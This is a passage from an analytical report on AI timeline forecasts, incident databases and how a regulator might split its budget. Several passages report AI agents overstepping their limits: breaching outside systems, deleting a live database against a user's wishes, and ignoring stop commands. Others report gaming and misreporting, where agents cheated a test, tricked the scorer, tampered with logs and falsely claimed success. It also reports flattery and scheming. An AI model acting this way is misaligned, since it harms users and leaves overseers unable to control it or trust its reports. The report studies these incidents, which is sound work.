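| | | Every occupation, as above | 2098 |
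| Epoch AI, on the AI Digest | 421 volunteers, around the start of 2025 | Every task, as above | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, April–May 2026 | Agreement by most of the panel that a system on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
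| Metaculus | About 1,800 volunteers, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| | About 1,900 volunteers, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | October 2032 |
| Playtech, on Cybernews | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | A system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031, though 22% said it already existed |

The experts disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

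### Why the dates differ

The widest gap is within AI Impacts' own surveys. In December 2024 researchers expected machines to be able to do every task 56 years before they could do every occupation, down from 69 years in 2023. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions were put to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers and should have held similar beliefs, so most of the gap seems to come from how they were thinking about the problem when they answered. That makes it hard to treat either date as what AI researchers believe.

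The answers on mathematics are also odd. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 the researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. In the 2024 survey that date moved later, to about 2054, while the date for machines that beat people at everything moved earlier, to 2042. These two dates do not strictly contradict each other, since human mathematicians have solved only one of the seven problems, but machines that were better and cheaper than every mathematician would probably not need another 12 years.

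The wording of a question can affect forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues report that dates can move by 10 to 15 years depending on framing, such as whether respondents are asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% or for the chance by a given year. The effect on small probabilities can be far larger. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the institute asked about human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a figure of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

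The Forecasting Research Institute also revised its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error. It had asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios, then reported the answers as probabilities of those scenarios. If everyone were certain that 28% of the panel would end up calling progress slow, the average answer would be 28%, even though nobody thought there was a 28% chance of slow progress. The question about general AI does not have this flaw, because panellists estimate the chance that more than half the panel will agree.

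The choice of respondents can matter as much as the question. The AI Digest's survey used AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence and ran at nearly the same time, but its median forecast was 12 years earlier. The AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, and three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. People who are worried about fast AI progress are more likely to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts' sample may be skewed the other way, because it probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names.

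The Forecasting Research Institute also uses "expert" broadly for its LEAP panel. Of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. Economists may know more than computer scientists about what would make a system commercially useful but less about whether anyone can build it.

Some answers are old. AI Impacts' latest survey was 21 months out of date when it appeared, so its respondents had not seen models that work on their own for hours. The institute's panel answered before the mathematical results of September 2026. But newer surveys do not always give earlier dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a survey run in 2012 and 2013 and reposted last year, gave an overall median of 2040. This is earlier than the date AI Impacts got a decade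 later, which may be because Müller and Bostrom set a lower bar, that AI could do most professions as well as a typical human.

### Whether current methods are enough

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Among respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. This is the strongest survey evidence for the doubts of LeCun and Marcus, although the survey predates most of the recent progress in agents and mathematics.

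Respondents to a Cybernews survey in October 2026 were more divided. About 52% thought general AI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be. The two surveys used different questions and different respondents, so the lower share in favour of a breakthrough does not show that researchers changed their minds.

Someone who thinks general AI requires a breakthrough may still expect one soon. In the Cybernews survey, 66% thought that general AI already existed or would exist within five years. If the same 103 people answered both questions, at least 18% must have held both beliefs. Researchers' doubts about current methods are therefore weak evidence for a late date unless the researchers also estimate how long a new method would take to find.

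### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament in 2022, and 38 of its questions have now resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that participants, and superforecasters most of all, underestimated how fast language models would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters also gave only about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that general AI existed. The institute's superforecasters had moved a long way by 2026, when they gave general AI roughly a 40% chance by 2047, though on a different definition.

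Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of more recent forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. The table lists forecasts he scored alongside those Epoch AI scored for 2025.

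| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cybench (computer intrusion), end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest) | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% (AI Digest) | 72.6% |
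| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest) | 80.9% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest) | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

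Todd slightly overstates one of these misses. He writes that most people expected a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that a model reached it in April. In the original forecasts, the median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May, was 3 hours 6 minutes, which exceeded only the public's median of three hours. The panel still looks too cautious, because models had made most of the predicted gain with more than seven months of 2026 left.

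Not quite everyone underestimated progress. The AI Digest's volunteers predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly. Months after they made that forecast, Todd predicted a lower score for 2026. The volunteers' worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that they did not extend the existing trend and that they expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would bring scrutiny.

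Todd blames some of his own errors on how he read percentages. Near the bottom of the scale, he writes, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster can allow for this by converting a score p into log-odds,

L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and extending L in a straight line. FrontierMath's best score was 2% when the AI Digest opened its survey and 40.7% at the end of 2025, so L rose by 3.5. The same rise in 2026 would give 96%, close to what happened. But OpenAI's o3 model had raised the starting score to 24% while the survey was still open, and a line drawn from there gives only 60%. Forecasters who reasoned in a similar way about SWE-bench Verified, expecting it to race through the steep middle of the curve, were too optimistic. Faulty problems in the test may account for some of the shortfall.

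The biggest surprise came in mathematics, where OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. If the proof holds, it came 28 years before AI Impacts' median forecast. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in a forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

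The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did better on the same subject. They gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one, which is an easier condition. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, although probably few of them thought it likely so soon.

### Forecasts that were too fast

The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* twice. For each number in the scenario, it compares how fast the real figure moved with how fast the fictional one did. A pace of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half speed. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) puts the overall pace at about 0.65. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than predicted, reaching 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months late, though its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction.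 The leading American companies were within two months of each other, whereas the scenario gave the fictional OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months.

In the scenario, AI reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 0.65 of the forecast pace, the same events would take 32 / 0.65, or 49 months, and finish in May 2029. At 0.8 they would finish in August 2028. Even if progress were a third slower than forecast, the date would be wrong by well under two years, provided the pace stayed constant and nothing else in the scenario was mistaken.

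Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9 in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the rise may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, on which the scenario had done badly. They said their biggest error was about public attention to AI, and they found no sign that China had merged its AI projects as the scenario said it would. The speed-up of AI research was also well behind schedule. After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, though, they judged the company to be five months ahead on that measure. Their grading of the scenario therefore depends heavily on a quantity that outsiders can barely observe.

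Other bold forecasts have a mixed record. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted general AI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fall away, as clearly wrong. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%, and the forecast looks no more likely now, given METR's finding that AI still mainly assists Anthropic's own researchers.

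Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or total employment. Todd had expected most of the economy to carry on much as before, and it has. The AI Digest's volunteers expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. These results support forecasters who expected slow diffusion. However, AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone predicted, even in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* gave its leading company annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

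### How independent the forecasters are

A survey of a thousand people carries less information if they all read the same chart. Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. Their average is then as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is two. Nobody has measured r for general AI, but people who follow the subject share many of their sources. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, helped to write *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* he gives even odds by 2034 of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and supports this with METR's time horizons. He also considers the AI Futures Project's model some of the best work on self-improvement.

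The AI Futures Project is unusually open about when its forecasters defer to others. In the August update, Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of the doubling time for AI's help with coding, partly because of the views of Lifland and of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He was struck that three methods then gave nearly the same date "independently", but he had chosen the inputs to all three. The forecasters admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while setting the inputs, but Lifland saw the simpler model's results before he set some of his.

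Money and reputation can also bias a forecast. Company leaders attract investors by promising powerful systems soon, and organisations that work on catastrophic risk attract donors when the risk seems close. A researcher whose speciality AI would make obsolete has a reason to expect that such systems are far off. Todd, who chose which forecasts to score, had argued in March 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and the AI Futures Project scores its own forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that outsiders test influential models. Epoch AI's scoring comes closest to this, although it worked with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest.

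### What the record implies for late dates

People who underestimated progress on benchmarks have not necessarily predicted general AI too late. Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagrees with Lifland mainly about how well benchmarks measure progress towards general AI, so he can accept rapid progress on them without changing his date. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored slightly worse on the year's questions than people who expected it later, though the difference was not statistically significant.

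How far to update depends on how much more likely the surprises were if general AI is close. Suppose someone gave general AI a 30% chance of arriving before 2035, and thinks the recent results were twice as likely if it does. That doubles the odds from 0.43 (0.3/0.7) to 0.86, which is a probability of 46%. Someone who agrees with Erdil would consider the results about equally likely either way and stay at 30%.

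The record further weakens the case of people whose late dates rest on expecting slow progress at measurable tasks, a group that seems to include many of the institute's panellists. In spring 2026 the median expert expected METR's 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The same panel gave even odds of reaching eight hours only by 2030. That is a little over one doubling from 3.4 hours, so the experts were in effect predicting that the doubling time would suddenly lengthen to about two and a half years. Even METR's slow long-run trend, starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, would reach eight hours around the beginning of 2027.

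The panel has been slow to revise its broader views. It rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

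Much of the remaining disagreement concerns whether AI will speed up AI research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Experts in AI forecasting gave 20% and superforecasters 8%, but forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. If a model reached that milestone in 2027, a superforecaster who had expected it much later than the trends suggest would therefore have to reconsider the chance of rapid progress as well as the date of the milestone.

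## What caused the AI harms recorded so far

Forecasts of general AI suggest how long a regulator has to prepare, but they are a poor guide to what is hurting people today. One side of the dispute claims that present dangers come mainly from poor data and deliberate misuse. As a rough test, collections of reported incidents support the claim about misuse fairly well and the one about data less well. Since 2026, the collections have also included break-ins that AI agents carried out without a criminal's orders.

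### How incidents get into the collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, which is modelled on similar records in aviation and computer security. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors combine reports of the same event into one numbered incident. Incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects AI incidents automatically from the news. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could.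 The models then sort the individual articles in the same way, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. The OECD does not verify the stories. It also warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a long-running scandal may be counted several times.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries on 12 November 2026, but many are not what most people would call accidents. One entry for 10 November, classed as an incident, is Qantas's plan to cut 850 office jobs while outsourcing work and adopting AI. Another from that day, classed as a hazard, is Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components for data centres.

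### What the counts show

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts them by theme.

| Theme | New incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political manipulation | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and official documents | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images of people who had not consented | 12 |
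| Privacy, reputation and other fake media | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusions or violence | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector power and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Scams, political manipulation and sexual images account for 64 of the 148 incidents, or 43%, and most of these involved someone who meant to deceive or hurt. At least six of the 11 incidents involving agents and cybersecurity were also attacks or crimes by people. The last two rows total only 13 incidents, and they contain most of the automated decisions about individuals, which is where one would look for data failures.

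The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project, uses a language model to classify the incidents in the database by cause. The project classified about half as intentional. The largest group involved malicious actors, mostly committing fraud, and the next largest involved failures and limitations of AI systems. The project also found that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell.

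An earlier classification on the AI Incident Database attributes 283 of 988 incidents to malicious actors, 261 to system failures and limitations, 219 to discrimination and toxic content, 109 to misinformation and 76 to privacy and security. It has no category for poor data. Even if poor data caused every case of discrimination and toxic content, poor data and malicious actors together would account for only 502 incidents, or 51%.

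A defender of the claim could also count many of the system failures. For example, a self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist may have been trained on too few examples of cyclists. A critic could exclude the cases in which a user deliberately asked for toxic content. Most entries rest on news stories whose authors had no access to the system, so there is too little evidence in the collection to determine whether the defender or the critic is right.

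The same classification lists AI as the main cause of 699 incidents and people as the main cause of only 281. These counts seem to count against the claim, because human causes include choosing poor training data, malicious design and improper use, but the classifier probably often attributed users' actions to the AI they used. It labelled 416 incidents intentional, so it must have labelled at least 127 both intentional and caused by AI, and AI systems are unlikely to have formed harmful intentions of their own that many times.

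Weighting the incidents by severity would help, but people disagree about severity too. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Which harms the counts miss

A collection built from news reports shows which harms people noticed and journalists covered. If type *i* has Nᵢ real incidents and each has a chance pᵢ of entering the collection, that type's expected share is about

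Nᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ Nⱼpⱼ.

Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants and criminals commit 100 deepfake frauds. Suppose also that one fraud in five reaches the database but only one rejection in 5,000 does, because few applicants learn why they were rejected. The database then holds 20 frauds and two wrongful rejections, although the rejections were 100 times as common. Similarly, the patients ranked too low by the hospital program in the 2019 study did not know it had scored them. The database would also count such a program as one incident, however many patients it affected.

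Incident counts are a poor measure of severity. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI targeting system, and one for an Arizona graduation ceremony where a name-reading system skipped some students. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a more detailed scheme that separates tangible harms, such as injury, from intangible ones, but only 214 incidents had been classified this way at the time.

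Stories reported only in local-language media are also easy to miss. After seeing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the country's media for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 incidents of political manipulation in the table come from Kosovo. A similar search in another country might have changed the table just as much. Atherton warns readers not to treat his groups as measures of frequency. The OECD's monitor seems less dependent on English-language coverage, as its entries for 10 November include stories from Serbia, Turkey, Bulgaria and South Korea.

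Journalists' interests change as well. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the OECD's records into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share of coverage, some are losing it and others get only occasional bursts. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022. The fall in discrimination could mean that companies had improved their systems, or that journalists no longer considered biased algorithms newsworthy.

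Small losses of control may be even harder to see. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that news-based databases miss technical incidents in which nobody dies, so they searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems. Among more than 183,420 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, they identified 698 incidents related to scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users do not share. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, which suggests that incidents nearly tripled relative to discussion.

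None of the 698 cases was catastrophic, and in some, a system openly disobeyed an instruction. Screenshots can be fake, and much of the rise may come from people giving agents more work. Even so, the "AI agents and cybersecurity" category had only 11 incidents in three months, which suggests that the press covers very few of these cases.

The same problems affect the overall trend. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 new incidents from August to October 2025, and Atherton's next roundup covers 108. The incident numbering implies 109 for the following three months, then 148, then 210 between the start of August and mid-November 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that the OECD's monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. It adds that changes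 in coverage and method can affect these totals. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Harm is probably rising as more people use AI, but these figures can't show how fast.

### Ten cases from 2025 and 2026

Individual cases are better evidence about causes than totals. The ten cases below cover all three sources of harm, and several rest on allegations that no court has tested.

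In July 2026 Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Two months earlier, according to the AI Incident Database, Meta's AI-assisted layoffs allegedly selected employees on protected leave disproportionately. It is unclear whether Meta's system treated time on leave as low output, but if it did, it made the same kind of mistake as the hospital program that treated low spending as good health.

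Two cases involved reported harm to an AI product's own users. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. The World Internet Conference notes that Replit then hurriedly separated development databases from those used by live businesses. In March 2025, GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a Californian man's delusions before he attempted suicide. A month later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, and partly blamed the weight that training had given to users' ratings. The update was released after the suicide attempt and so cannot have caused it, but it shows how such ratings can train a model to agree with people.

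Some cases began with people who intended harm. Taipei prosecutors indicted 57 people in September 2026 over a romance scam that allegedly used voice cloning to take at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 victims. In late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let users sexualise photographs of real women and minors. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and xAI later restricted its image tools.

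The third is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes falsely reported success. Some security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

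The last three cases are break-ins by AI agents, and there is no sign that a person ordered any of them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face the same month. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

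In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health department website. The OECD's summary gives no cause. In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded by announcing an AI safety regulator, with rapid incident reporting and penalties.

The table shows whether each of three changes would have prevented the harm. "Disputed" means that the facts are contested or that the answer depends on the cause, about which people reasonably disagree.

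| Case | Better data? | No malicious user? | A less capable model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord's wrongful bans | Probably | No | No |
| Meta's layoffs | Disputed: the bias is an allegation | No | No |
| Replit's deleted database | No | No | Disputed: a weaker system could not have acted alone, but a better one might have obeyed |
| GPT-4o and a user's delusions | Disputed: user ratings may have rewarded flattery | No | Disputed: a less fluent model might have been less convincing |
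| Taiwanese romance scam | No | Yes | Probably not: such scams are older than AI |
| Grok's sexualised images | Disputed: removing sexual images from training might have helped | Yes | Yes |
| Espionage with Claude Code | No | Yes | Yes, at that scale, though how much the AI did is disputed |
| Anthropic's test breaches | Disputed: the models had false information about the test | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face breach | Disputed: the cause may lie in training | No | Yes |
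| Australian health website | Unknown | No, as far as is known | Probably |

### What the cases say about frequency and direction

Ten hand-picked cases can't show how common each cause is. The collections are still the best evidence of frequency, and misuse is the most common cause in them. The World Internet Conference similarly places misuse, damage to the reliability of information and failures of critical systems among the most pressing present concerns. Break-ins by agents are rare compared with misuse. Data failures also rank well below misuse, but they are the harms a news-based count is most likely to miss, so their low rank is weak evidence that they matter less.

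Capability matters more in the recent cases. All five cases in which a less capable model would clearly or probably have prevented the harm came to light in November 2025 or later. Two of these, the Grok images and the espionage campaign, also needed a malicious user, so they are misuse that AI progress made possible. Booth likewise links the growth of deepfake incidents to rapid improvements in the quality and accessibility of deepfakes.

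But the older kinds of failure still occur. The Discord bans and the allegation against Meta both date from 2026, and better models would not necessarily have prevented either.

If the table had a column for careless deployment, that column would probably have the most entries. Discord could have had a person review the bans before they took effect. Replit could have separated its databases earlier, and xAI could have restricted its image tools before releasing the update. Better isolation would probably have prevented the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic. The romance scam and the espionage campaign seem to be the only cases that ordinary care by the company deploying the system could have done little to prevent. The claim about present harm is therefore much better supported when it includes careless deployment, as AlgorithmWatch's version does, than when it mentions only data and misuse.

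### Whether the agent breaches were early losses of control

People who study the 2026 breaches disagree about how much ordinary carelessness explains them. The case for blaming carelessness is strongest for Anthropic's incidents. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic blames a test in which Claude was told it had no internet access but was connected to the internet. The test's fictional target also had the same name as a real website. These errors make the incidents partly data-quality failures. A human security tester given the same instructions might have attacked the same website.

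The Hugging Face breach is harder to explain this way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents, running separately, that communicated through an unapproved channel. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to trick the program that scored them, and tried to tamper with logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring program worked. The World Internet Conference draws the same distinction between the companies, describing OpenAI's model as getting round controls and Anthropic's test environments as letting models reach outside systems by mistake.

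Weak security explains how the agents got out but not why they attacked something unrelated to their task. However, OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had deliberately reduced their safeguards, so the breach is not direct evidence of how a released model would behave in an office.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, regards the breaches as early losses of control. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places them at Level 2 on IST's scale, citing deception, scheming and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, among other behaviours. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes monitoring seven such indicators. Some are easier to apply than others. A log can show that an agent used a server without permission, but calling the act scheming means judging what the agent was trying to do and whether it was hiding it.

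The agents were pursuing ends that nobody had authorised, since OpenAI says that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. It is less clear whether people could readily stop them. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. No agent appears to have successfully resisted being shut down, but for about a week nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents needed to be shut down.

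This seems to have been a small, temporary loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* distinguishes between deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, and the breach looks much closer to the mild end of that scale. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. That depends on whether the next such group of agents is as easy to contain, which no one can tell from this case.

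The most direct way to test the two explanations is to reproduce the behaviour. Suppose investigators run a model 200 times in a sealed simulation that repeats the original mistakes, and 200 times in one that states truthfully which systems are off limits. If the model attacks forbidden systems in 60 runs with the mistakes and two without them, misconfiguration explains nearly all of the attacks. If the numbers are 60 and 50, accurate instructions prevent few attacks, and the tendency comes mostly from the model.

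Investigators could also look for the behaviour's origin in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks outsiders need to search training data for similar incidents, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They could then remove parts of the data and retrain to see whether the behaviour disappears. The investigation at OpenAI was much more limited, with three people on site for a total of six days.

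Establishing what the models represented as true is harder. An agent that recognised a real website as real and continued is more worrying than one that mistook it for part of an exercise. Anthropic has listed as unresolved whether its models knowingly disregarded evidence that parts of their environment were real. According to MINT Research's summary of his criticism, the researcher Tim Hua argues that all three models rationalised their actions. He also cites work by the research group FAR AI, which found that training on tasks where models can cheat may stop them from representing the cheating internally as deception. If so, a transcript with no sign of deceit would be poor evidence of an innocent mistake. Hua wants Anthropic to examine the models' internal states and to test versions saved at different stages of training.

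Similar behaviour outside security tests would also be evidence that misconfiguration is not the whole explanation. There is already some weak evidence of such behaviour. In February 2026 an agent built with the software OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment despite her commands to stop, and many of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found came from everyday use. In late October agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit flaws in Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. That was also during a test, but Trajectory Labs said the models were publicly available.

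## How to choose priorities when the date is uncertain

A regulator that has studied the forecasts and the record of harms still has to divide its budget. A simple model helps by separating the effect of the date from the effects of other judgements people often mix up with it.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose the regulator spends a share x of its budget on the risks of general AI and the remaining 1 − x on present harms. Let p be the chance that general AI arrives during the years the budget is meant to cover. A is the benefit of work on general AI if it does arrive, and B is the benefit of work on present harms. The regulator chooses x to maximise

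pA ln x + B ln(1 − x).

The logarithms represent diminishing returns. Going from one auditor to two does as much good as going from ten to twenty, because the first auditors can start with the worst programs. At the best split, moving a little more money in either direction gains nothing, so pA/x equals B/(1 − x), and

x = pA / (pA + B).

The table sets B at 1 and shows how many of the regulator's thirty new staff would work on general AI.

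| Chance of general AI (p) | Share if A = 10 | Staff | Share if A = 1 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 10 | 5% | 1 |
| 35% | 78% | 23 | 26% | 8 |
| 65% | 87% | 26 | 39% | 12 |

These numbers are illustrative. The 35% and 65% are the ends of the range that the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave in November for the probability that their closest equivalent to general AI would arrive before 2028. Someone with long timelines might use 5%.

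Since only the ratio pA/B matters, making the stakes, A, ten times as high has the same effect as making general AI ten times as likely. Someone who gives general AI a 5% chance and sets A at 10 would assign it more staff than someone who gives it a 35% chance and sets A at 1. Two officials could therefore argue about dates without noticing that they mainly disagree about A.

A depends on both the size of the catastrophe and how much the work would reduce the danger. If thirty people could do nothing useful about a superhuman system, A would be small however terrible the outcome. B is easier to estimate, at least in good cases such as the hospital program whose bias fell by 84% after retraining, while nobody has a comparable measurement for A.

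A commenter on Miles Brundage's *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) suggested the simpler rule that twice the probability of general AI justifies spending twice as much on a given result. This rule nearly matches the model when the share is small. With A at 1, doubling p from 5% to 10% raises the share from 4.8% to 9.1%. But with A at 10, doubling p from 35% to 70% raises it only from 78% to 88%, since the share already includes most of the money.

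The model leaves out the staff other bodies already employ, and counting them can reverse which risk should get most of the regulator's people. Suppose other bodies employ 70 people on general AI and nobody on audits. With p at 35% and A at 10, the best split of all 100 people puts 78 on general AI. The regulator should then assign only 8 of its 30 people to general AI and the other 22 to audits, even though it thinks general AI matters more.

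The model also leaves out misuse that grows with AI progress before general AI arrives. A regulator could add a third term for this, and each risk would then get a share in proportion to its weight. Work that helps with several risks at once, such as collecting incident reports, is hard to assign to a single term. The logarithms guarantee that every risk gets something, so that part of the advice is an assumption rather than a finding. Loi and colleagues hold that benefits to some people do not cancel violations of other people's rights, and anyone who agrees will object to putting A and B on one scale.

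### Safeguards that take years to build

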